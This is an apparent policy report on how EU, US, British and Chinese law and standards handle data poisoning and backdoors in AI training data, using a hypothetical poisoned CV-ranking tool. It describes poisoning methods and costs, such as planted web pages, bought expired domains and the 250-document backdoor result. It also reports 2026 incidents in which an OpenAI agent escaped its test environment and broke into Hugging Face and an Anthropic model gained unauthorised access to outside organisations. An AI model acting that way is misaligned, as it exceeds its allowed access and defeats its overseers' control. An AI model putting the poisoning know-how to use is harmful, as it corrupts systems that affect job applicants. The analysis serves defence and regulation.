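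The public summary is even less suited to finding a few planted documents. In its template, the AI Office asks most developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they took text from, ranked by the amount of content. An attacker's small website would be unlikely to make the list, and if someone planted comments on a large website, the list would show only that site's name. The summary could reveal larger problems, such as heavy use of one government's news sites, if those sites supplied enough text.

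Developers that publish a model's weights under a free licence must still publish a summary of the training data, but they do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model, unless the model has systemic risk. To investigate a model properly, a company needs both its weights and a record of how the developer filtered the data. It could scan an open model's weights for backdoors but might have no record of the filtering, whereas with a closed model it would have a right to some of that information but could not examine the weights.

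### Duties for models with systemic risk

The developer has further duties if its model poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could seriously affect the EU market, public safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Engineers usually estimate the number of operations as six for each weight and each token of training text. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens:

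6 × 8,000,000,000 × 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

This is about a fourteenth of the threshold, yet such a model could easily rank CVs. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act places no robustness or cybersecurity duties on developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk. If the academy poisoned this model, the Act would require the software company, but not the developer that let the poison in, to deal with it.

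*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. *Recital 114* (European Commission) states that the cybersecurity duty applies even when another company has built the model into its product.

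Unlike Article 15, Article 55 does not name data poisoning. Nolte and colleagues note that a recital mentions cyberattacks, leaks, theft and attempts to get around safety measures, and infer that "cyberattacks" includes the attacks in Article 15. The inference is sensible, but a developer could argue that copying a public web page involves no cyberattack. Article 55 also does not require robustness to accidental causes, even for the most powerful models. Nolte and colleagues suspect this omission comes from the late and difficult negotiations over general-purpose models, which the Act's first draft did not address.

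It is also debatable whether the "adequate" protection in Article 55 means less than the "appropriate" protection in Article 15. The French, German, Spanish and Italian versions of the Act each use the same word for both, which suggests that lawmakers intended no difference, although in everyday English something adequate is merely good enough.

The Code of Practice gives developers more detailed guidance, which they may use to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the safety and security chapter covers insider risks as well as measures to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft. These categories apply much more clearly to a contractor who tampers with post-training data than to a stranger who publishes web pages for the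 developer to collect. Tamponi and colleagues find that the Code, like the Act, leaves robustness underspecified.

Following the Code also gives less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, explains that only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity. As of that update, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. A developer that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

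### Research and testing before release

The planted pages reach the model during development, when much of the Act does not yet apply. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Nolte and colleagues describe a similar exemption for high-risk systems, which ends when the provider tests the system under real-world conditions. The software company can try its tool on old CVs without meeting Article 15, but a trial that ranks real applicants would not be exempt.

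Some exemption is hard to avoid, because researchers who study poisoning have to train poisoned models on purpose. The exemption does not excuse a developer that releases such a model. Recital 114 calls for evaluation "in particular prior to" a model's first placing on the market, and the technical documentation must cover the training process. The exemption matters more when a model is never released. If a developer discovers the academy's pages during training and abandons the model, it arguably has no duty under Article 53 to document what it found, and other developers may then collect the same pages.

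According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as being on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service. Purely internal processes are exempt only if they are not essential to a product or service for others, do not affect people's rights, and use a model without systemic risk. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen its own job applicants would probably fail the second condition.

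Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made it urgent to settle how far Article 55 applies before a model is released. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Neither incident involved poisoning. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the research exemption puts such testing outside the Act.

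*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases. Article 55 supports this reading, because it requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if the duty began only on release. OpenAI's report stated that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in its incident. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans have suggested it could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. No court has yet decided whether the Act covers unreleased models.

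### What authorities can enforce

The duties of model developers have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models within the Commission, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the new dates, which the Digital Omnibus set in 2026, partly because the necessary standards were late. The law firm Cobalt lists recruitment among the uses that fall under the earlier of these dates.

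| Requirement | Who must meet it | Applies from | Enforceable in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53: documentation and training summary | Developers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open models | 2 August 2025 | Yes |
| Article 55: evaluation, risk reduction and cybersecurity | Developers of models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Yes |
| Articles 10 and 15: listed uses such as hiring | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | No |
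| Articles 10 and 15: AI in regulated products | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2028 | No |

Article 55 is therefore the only one of the three provisions that can already be used against a company, and it does not mention data poisoning. If the academy's scheme came to light today, the AI Office could demand the developer's technical documentation and, if the model posed systemic risk, its evaluations. For another year, no authority could penalise the software company under Article 15 for selling the poisoned tool, and employers could keep using it.

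The AI Office has begun to use its new powers. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over voluntarily were insufficient, and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests concerned issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models, but she did not mention training data. By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies, and Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

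## Why technical standards and laws arrive late

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties in Articles 10 and 15 partly because the European standards meant to explain them did not exist yet. Scholars of technology and law have argued for decades about why rules come late. Faster committees would help if the cause is slow procedure, but they would only produce a vague standard sooner if nobody knows how to test for poisoned data.

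### Theories of regulatory lag

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can easily redirect it but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries have grown up around the technology, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". One of his cases was lead in petrol, which refiners and car makers had spent decades adapting to. Collingridge wanted governments to prefer choices whose mistakes they could notice early and reverse cheaply, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

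Language models fit the later half of this dilemma well. A developer can easily drop a suspicious website from its data before training. Afterwards, removing the website's influence may require retraining the model from scratch, and other companies may already have built products on it. The earlier half fits poorly, because researchers had published poisoning attacks 15 years before the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so ignorance of the basic danger cannot explain the delay.

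Gary Marchant, an American law professor, offered a different explanation in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), a chapter in a book he co-edited on the "pacing problem". He argued that technologies change faster and faster, while many laws assume that what they regulate will stay much the same. Legislatures, agencies and courts have also become slower to adjust, so on this view even a regulator who knows about a danger will be late.

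Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, disputes the idea that law always lags behind technology. Many new devices need no new law. Stealing a phone, for example, is theft, just like stealing a watch. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she distinguishes four problems that technical change can cause. The table applies them to training data.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| A new activity may need its own rule | A propaganda network publishes articles for crawlers to copy |
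| Nobody is sure how an existing rule applies | Article 10 may or may not cover another company's pretraining data |
| A rule covers too much or too little | Article 55 requires cybersecurity but not robustness to accidents |
| A rule has lost its justification | A limit on the percentage of bad data makes little sense if the number of poisoned documents decides the outcome |

A court or an official guideline can settle the uncertainty about Article 10, but only lawmakers can extend Article 55. Calling all four problems "lag" hides this difference and suggests that acting faster would fix each one.

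In Europe, the law arrived before the technical standards it relied on. The AI Act named data poisoning in 2024, before anyone had agreed how a provider should show that a system resists it.

### Nearly 41 months to the first standard

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021. The Commission asked them for standards on 22 May 2023, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission's president from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The AI Act was still a proposal when the Commission made this request.

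| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with an April 2025 deadline |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission amends the request and sets a new deadline of August 2025 |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| October 2025 | Their technical boards adopt measures to finish by the end of 2026 |
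| May 2026 | The draft cybersecurity standard goes out for comment |
| October 2026 | EN 18286, on quality management, becomes the first harmonised standard |

The standards look late partly because the planning was optimistic. The August 2025 deadline was never realistic, since *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) had reported two months before the Commission set it that CEN-CENELEC expected to finish in 2026. The original deadline may not have been realistic either. It allowed 23 months for the whole set of standards, but EN 18286 alone took nearly 41.

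A standard can exist for some time before it has any legal effect. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's national quality portal, Portail Qualité, listed EN 18286 as published in July, while the European Parliament's research service dates its publication as a harmonised standard to October. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, which presumably accounts for much of the gap.

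As of 21 October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act. The drafts that Portail Qualité lists as most important cover subjects including risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, bias, datasets and cybersecurity. None has "robustness" in its title, although some may deal with it. An international committee has published a series of standards on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Providers can use that series today, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act unless the Commission cites it.

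### A draft standard on poisoning

The most relevant draft for data poisoning is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a cybersecurity standard numbered prEN 18282. It is meant to support Article 15(5), the Act's paragraph on attacks. In May 2026 it entered the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft.

A provider who follows prEN 18282 first describes the system and the conditions in which it will run, then identifies the vulnerabilities, threats and risks specific to AI, chooses measures against them, tests the system and documents the work. For both data poisoning and model poisoning, the draft has clauses on the five kinds of measure listed in the Act: those that prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The draft defines control as limiting the consequences of an attack over time, so that the system can keep running at an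 acceptable level of risk.

The maker of the hiring tool in the earlier example could carry out these five tasks now, without waiting for the final text. It could vet whoever supplies past hiring decisions, scan the model for backdoors, suspend the tool if a scan found one, and retrain it on clean data. It could also require a person to review every rejection, to limit the damage from anything it had missed.

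The draft defines data poisoning more broadly than the Act. Article 15 describes it as manipulation of the training data, while the draft also includes data that a system retrieves while in use, such as a web page that a chatbot looks up. Like the Act, however, the draft requires an attacker, because it defines cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties". It would not cover two thousand sincerely mistaken blog posts about vaccines or, arguably, the training academy's true stories about its graduates. Those cases belong to data governance, which the draft expressly does not replace.

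Nolte and colleagues had left open whether Article 15(5) includes organisational measures as well as technical ones. The draft's scope covers both, but the controls it recommends for organisations are in an annex marked "informative", which in a standard means optional guidance.

The draft has a chapter on verification, with clauses on when in a system's life to test, on "poisoning resistance testing" and on acceptance criteria. The poisoning clause is less than a page long, which leaves little room to specify which triggers, doses and model sizes a test should cover, although the results of poisoning experiments depend heavily on all three. Still, the draft's scope commits it to providing "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. If the final version provides them, inspectors will be able to judge measures against those criteria instead of relying only on the word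 "appropriate".

One of the draft's guiding principles could weaken those criteria. It states that AI security techniques are more mature for some types of system than for others. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", a provider can use alternative measures and justify them in the technical documentation.

This flexibility is reasonable because no provider could meet a standard that required proof that a language model has no backdoors. But providers assess themselves for most listed uses, including hiring, and they could call a measure "not reasonably attainable" simply because it costs more than they want to spend. A company might skip the backdoor scan, document why scanners are unreliable, and still expect the presumption of conformity. A market surveillance authority could reject that reasoning, but only if it asked for the documentation and employed someone able to judge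 it.

The draft, prEN 18282, was still under development in October 2026. EN 18286 is a rough guide to how long the remaining steps may take. CEN-CENELEC was preparing to open the enquiry on EN 18286 in the autumn of 2025, and it became a harmonised standard about 11 months later. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would be harmonised around April 2027, about seven months before the duties for hiring tools begin. A disputed enquiry or a critical review by the Commission could easily delay it by that long.

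Some providers may have another way to comply. Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed the high-risk duties, repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, a general EU law on the security of digital products. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. A declaration that dealt only with passwords and software updates would therefore not show compliance on data poisoning.

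### What slowed the drafting

The dates suggest that immature science was not the main cause of the delay, though it is the most obvious explanation because so little can be proved about poisoned models. EN 18286 deals with how a company organises its work, which required no new research, and its drafters could look to a 2023 international standard on AI management. It still took about 30 months to get from the request to the enquiry, while the cybersecurity draft took 36. If the missing science accounts for the whole difference, it added about six months. This compares only two standards, and other things may have held up either one, but it indicates that most of the delay had causes common to both.

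The weak science probably affects the content of standards rather than their timing. Drafters who do not know how to test for a backdoor can still finish a clause on testing by keeping it short and allowing alternatives. The standard can then arrive on time without settling how to do the test.

One shared cause of the delays was that the law kept changing. The drafters began with a request based on the Commission's proposal, and the final Act appeared 14 months later. The Commission did not amend its request to match the Act until June 2025, after the original deadline had passed. In February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts, according to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman. Officials attending the committee also look for problems that would later prevent a standard from being cited. These checks can save time overall, but they give drafters more to revise.

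Reaching consensus also takes time. In standards work, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest, which doesn't require unanimity but is much harder to reach than a majority. The two bodies have members from 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as Britain and Türkiye. The cybersecurity draft also had to appear in three official languages.

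The boards of CEN and CENELEC evidently thought procedure was a large part of the problem, and in mid-October 2025 they adopted measures to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls these measures exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then pass them to the working groups for final comments. If a draft did well in the enquiry, the committee could skip the formal vote that normally follows.

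Skipping the vote saves time only at the end of the process, and most of the delay comes at the beginning. The cybersecurity draft took three years to reach its enquiry, so cutting the last stage could not have prevented the missed deadlines. The small drafting group is probably the more useful measure because it addresses the longer, earlier stage.

Skipping the vote also delays corrections, because the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If a researcher points out during the enquiry that a poisoning test would miss triggers that work only half the time, the published standard could still contain the faulty test. Providers who passed it could still gain a presumption of conformity if the Commission cited the standard. CEN-CENELEC plans to start on the next version immediately after publication, which limits the damage but doesn't set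 a date for the correction.

New research faces the same wait because a committee has to stop reviewing research at some point in order to publish. The May 2026 draft came out seven months after the study of 250 poisoned documents, so the committee could have taken that result into account. But the draft came out five months before the experiments in which poisoned pretraining data made an agent run an attacker's script. This is a fairly pure example of Marchant's pacing problem, although the people involved were aware of the danger.

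The evidence that experts are scarce is mostly indirect. Portail Qualité counts 28 Luxembourg delegates who can follow both the European and the international committee, which together had 83 standards in development in July 2026. Larger countries can send more people, but AI companies and universities also want the few specialists who can build a poisoning test. The boards chose to rely on experts who were already active, which suggests that they did not expect to find many new ones quickly.

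### Who writes the standards

Industry influence is harder to assess because outsiders cannot easily find out who takes part in setting the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that AI standard-setting was "dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants, and the committee's minutes and working documents made public.

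The group had first asked the European Commission for some of this information. The Commission answered that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing whom the experts worked for. Yet according to its reply to the Ombudsman, seven Commission officials are registered as observers on the committee, including five from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation.

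The group bases its legal argument on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In James Elliott Construction (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. The group cites the later Public.Resource.Org case to argue that openness and transparency must apply to these standards. The Commission accepted that it must monitor the work and review the results, but maintained that it may not interfere with the technical content.

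On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration in the case. A news release, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), followed two days later. According to the case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed the standards themselves. The Ombudsman also stressed that measures so important to EU law need transparent procedures. She encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions, but she cannot compel the Commission to act on them.

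None of this establishes that companies slowed the work down. Those that want to sell high-risk systems benefit from an early standard because they need to know what will count as compliance, while those that would rather avoid the duties benefit from a late one because the delay became an official reason for postponing them. Published affiliations and minutes would let outsiders check which interest prevailed in a particular clause, such as the one on alternative measures. Without them, the claim that industry dominated the work is plausible but largely untestable.

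Publishing minutes takes little time, but bringing in more consumer groups, trade unions and small companies could slow the committee because it would have more views to reconcile. CEN-CENELEC already describes participation in its AI committee as the widest in European AI standardisation. For the most delayed standards, however, a small drafting group now writes the first complete text, so fewer people take part at that stage.

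### The decision to postpone

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the standards in its Digital Omnibus. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the rules would start to apply once support tools such as harmonised standards were available. The proposal also set latest dates for the rules to apply. Before those dates, any company that wanted more time would have had a reason to prolong the drafting of the standards.

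Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Accounts of their decision differ on details such as the adoption date, so the regulation's own text is the safest guide. The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026, but the regulation is dated 8 July. The Official Journal of the European Union published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Postponement |
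|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The postponement took effect six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun. By then, companies had spent money preparing for the August deadline.

The regulation's preamble gives practical reasons for the delay. Without standards or guidance, compliance would have cost much more than lawmakers had expected, and authorities in different countries might have interpreted the same requirement differently. Many of those authorities were not ready. The preamble notes that common specifications, which the Commission can adopt when standards are missing, were also late, so private standards bodies were not solely responsible. A hiring company told in August 2026 to be "resilient" to poisoning would have had no harmonised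 standard to follow and, in some countries, perhaps no functioning authority to ask.

The European Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and its press release describes the delay as a way to prevent legal uncertainty. The Stack's *EU kicks AI Act's strictest regs down the road* quotes Henna Virkkunen as saying the changes would "make it easier to innovate without lowering the bar on safety", but describes them as weakening the law.

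Critics object to the postponement for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU only gave itself more time. If the requirements are the problem, delaying them does not make them easier to meet.

Those who want the protection sooner object that the duties never depended on the standards, which are voluntary. By August 2026, a provider could have kept records of who supplied its data, tested its filters by planting poisoned data, and documented both. Waiting for a complete set of standards also delayed the parts of the law that needed them least.

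That objection is persuasive for record-keeping but much less so for robustness, because the provider and the authority would have been arguing over what the word means. Lawmakers could have started the simpler duties on time and postponed the rest. By July 2026, however, the original date was weeks away and many authorities were not in place, so even the simpler duties would have been difficult to enforce consistently across the EU.

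Lawmakers can also act quickly, as the same regulation went from proposal to signature in less than eight months. Besides postponing the duties on robustness, it banned AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. Lawmakers cited the widespread use of such tools in the preamble as the reason for the ban. This was Bennett Moses's problem of a new activity that needs its own rule. The harm was publicly visible, whereas people harmed by a backdoor in a hiring tool never learn of it.

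The ban could start without a technical standard, but compliance is still hard to check. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such images must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which the preamble measures by the state of the art. Authorities will have to decide case by case what that means. Lawmakers got the ban in force quickly by accepting this uncertainty, even though they gave the same uncertainty as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

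The new dates leave little room for delay. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties apply, to give providers guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale, and other documents are also still to come. If the standards or the guidance are late again, the duties will begin anyway unless lawmakers amend the Act again. The first postponement makes a second easier to imagine, so a company might reasonably hesitate to pay for a backdoor scan until it is sure the date will hold.

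The delay's longest-lasting effect may come from the rule on products already on the market. High-risk systems first sold before their duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. According to the regulation's preamble, a provider that lawfully sells a single unit in time can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without additional obligations. The original Act contained this exemption, but the later start date gives providers of listed systems another 16 months to qualify. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they were sold before the duties began.

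If the hiring company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can therefore keep selling the same tool for years without meeting Article 15, even if the model inside contains a backdoor. It might lose the exemption by replacing the model, though it is unclear whether retraining the old one on new hiring decisions would count as a significant change of design. Collingridge warned that technologies become hard to change once people depend on them. The rule could add to that difficulty by discouraging a company from replacing a suspect model, because the replacement might bring the full set of duties.

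## What the United States, Britain and China require

As of December 2026, no general law in the United States or Britain requires companies to check the AI models they build or sell for poisoned data. Both governments have published advice on the subject, and California requires developers to disclose some related information. China goes further, with a national standard under which providers of generative AI services should sample their training data and inspect their models for backdoors, although the standard's numerical tests are for banned content, not poisoning.

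The wording of these documents is a poor guide to their legal force. The British code and the Chinese standard both use "shall", as a statute would. A British company can ignore the code without penalty, but a Chinese provider that ignores the standard may struggle to get its service through a government filing.

### Advice from US agencies

The US government's most complete description of poisoning is NIST's AI 100-2, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues approved in March 2025. It gives companies and agencies common names for attacks and defences, but nobody has to use them. A law or contract could adopt its definitions, which would avoid the problem the EU has with undefined terms such as "model flaws".

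In May 2025 the US National Security Agency published more practical advice, *AI Data Security*, written with two other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, Australia and New Zealand. *AI Data Security* is mainly for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends that they record where data came from, digitally sign each revision and check for tampering.

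Some of this advice works very well against particular attacks, such as buying expired domains that a public dataset links to. The agencies estimate that controlling enough of a dataset to poison it costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. The dataset's curator can counter this attack by publishing a cryptographic hash for each item, a short code that changes if the item changes. Anyone who downloads the data can then discard any item that no longer matches its hash.

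Hashes cannot protect a developer who crawls the web directly, because there is no trusted original to compare with. For crawled data, the agencies suggest relying on consensus, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would stop someone with a single blog, but a propaganda network could still pass the check by repeating a story across dozens of its own sites.

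The agencies also urge buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from "known compromised data". Because the certificate covers only known problems, a supplier who has never looked for poison can sign it honestly. A more useful certificate would state which tests the supplier ran and the results. The agencies make a very similar recommendation elsewhere, saying that developers should ideally provide test results to show that their filters work.

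The agencies advise adding more clean data so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them, provided the poisoned examples are few. In the gibberish experiments five months later, however, 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well however much clean text surrounded them. Adding clean data may still help against other attacks, since the agent experiments did not settle whether dilution matters, but a company should not rely on it.

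The agencies' way of telling an attack from an accident has a similar weakness. They suggest that a gradual change in a model's performance probably comes from changing inputs, while an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack, but a backdoor doesn't affect performance until someone uses the trigger.

The guidance explains that it contains no firm rule on filtering because methods for removing malicious data from web-scale collections are still being researched, which makes it "currently impractical to prescribe precise methods". That is a good reason not to require a particular filter, but a weaker reason not to require a test, because a regulator can ask what share of planted poison a filter catches without specifying how the filter works.

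Banerjee and Aarne think the existing guidance is far from adequate. The think tank RAND has published a framework for protecting model weights from theft, but they find no equivalent for model integrity that maps the threats and gives concrete defensive advice. They doubt that market incentives alone will produce the necessary research and investment. Yet the security frameworks they ask NIST to write would also be voluntary.

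### What the states require

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so the broadest binding rules come from the states. Three laws come closest to addressing training data and model security.

| Law | In force in December 2026? | Who has the main duties | Duty closest to data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Publish a summary of the training data |
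| California SB 53 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Large developers of the most computationally expensive models | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Large developers of similar models | Publish and follow a safety framework |

AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system. The developer must name the datasets' sources or owners, give their rough size, and state when it collected the data and whether it used synthetic data. It must also disclose whether it cleaned or modified the datasets, and for what purpose. The law does not require developers to clean their data or check it for poisoning, so a developer that only removed duplicates can report that and still comply.

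The summary could still help a buyer, who could question a developer that mentions no screening for manipulated text or check the claims of one that does. The law also applies to companies that substantially modify someone else's system, including by fine-tuning, so a buyer may get information from more than one company. But a high-level summary, like the EU's public summary, would not reveal 250 planted pages.

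SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, broadly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Training the 8-billion-weight model from the earlier CV-ranking example took about a 140th of SB 53's threshold. Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

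A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". This wording clearly covers an employee who secretly edits the weights, but it fits a stranger's poisoned web page as poorly as the EU's reference to "unauthorised third parties" does.

SB 53 could still create a duty to look for backdoors indirectly. Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer would therefore have a legal reason to scan each new model for backdoors only if its framework promised to do so. This gives cautious companies a reason to make vague promises, though buyers and journalists can compare the frameworks.

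New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The act sets a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents, but neither law specifically requires a search for poisoned data.

### Attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, and Congress has not overridden them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one attempt to do so, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

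The three state laws therefore remain law, and the November midterm elections are unlikely to change this soon. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of American rules to continue, although the election results could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Overriding these laws would remove little protection against poisoned data, because none of them requires anyone to look for it. A three-year freeze could matter more by preventing new requirements. If scanners became reliable enough for critical uses during the freeze, a state it covered might be unable to require them.

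### Using government contracts

A government can also set conditions as a customer. A federal agency can write a backdoor scan into a contract and refuse to buy without it. This does not require a definition of "appropriate" robustness for the whole economy, and the agency can tighten the terms in its next contract.

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees argued for using this power against Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) followed a seven-month investigation that included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) lists the models' origin, data and training among the subjects the committees examined. The committees concluded that American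 companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best.

The chairmen's main argument is a comparison with the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that their equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. This is Collingridge's dilemma, except that the warning came early and buyers did not act on it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to trace than radio equipment, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

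*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also called for an AI bill of materials (a list of a product's components) and systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

A ban would depend heavily on the bill of materials. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) describes research by Cisco showing that a country-of-origin label can hide which earlier models a product was built on. An American company may sell a fine-tuned Chinese model under an American name, and the customer can't easily tell without a record of the models it was built on.

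Even a perfectly enforced ban would be a crude defence against poisoning. It would exclude developers whom the US government suspects of planting backdoors themselves, which is a reasonable aim for military or intelligence work. But American developers also crawl the open web, hire contractors and buy datasets, so outsiders can try to poison their models too. The ban would exclude clean Chinese models while still allowing poisoned American ones.

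The proposed evaluations come closer to addressing the problem. The chairmen warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, and the experiments on backdoors support this warning. But those experiments don't depend on the developer's nationality, so an agency with a good backdoor test would learn more by applying it to every model it planned to use than by applying it only to Chinese ones.

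The report is not binding. If agencies adopted its recommendation on contracts, the rule would cover work for the government but not Airbnb's customer service. Congress has already gone a little further for the military. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop security requirements for its AI contractors and lists data poisoning among the supply-chain risks to address. This is probably the closest that federal law comes to a duty to check for poisoned data, but it will bind suppliers only through their contracts.

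### Britain's voluntary code

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its data-protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and secure, but much poisoned training text contains no personal data. The training academy's web pages, for example, could praise its courses without mentioning any graduates.

Britain's main document on the subject is the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to retirement and apply to developers, companies that operate the systems and whoever controls the data. The code is voluntary and is not meant for researchers whose models will not be deployed.

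The code is unusually realistic in assuming that a developer will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all. It therefore tells developers to document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how they used it. The record should include at least the source, such as a web page's address, and the date and time of collection.

This fits what researchers know. If somebody reports that a website contained poisoned data, the developer can search its records for that address in seconds, then decide whether to retrain the model or return to an earlier version. The method depends on someone detecting and reporting the attack. It also works less well if the attacker posted comments on a popular site, because the address would match thousands of innocent pages too.

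The code also covers companies that build on other people's models. They should repeat evaluations on a model they intend to use, examine logs for signs of poisoning and other unexpected behaviour, and be able to justify in writing any use of a poorly documented component. A hiring company that did all this might still miss a backdoor, but it would at least have had to ask its supplier about the training data and record why it accepted the answer.

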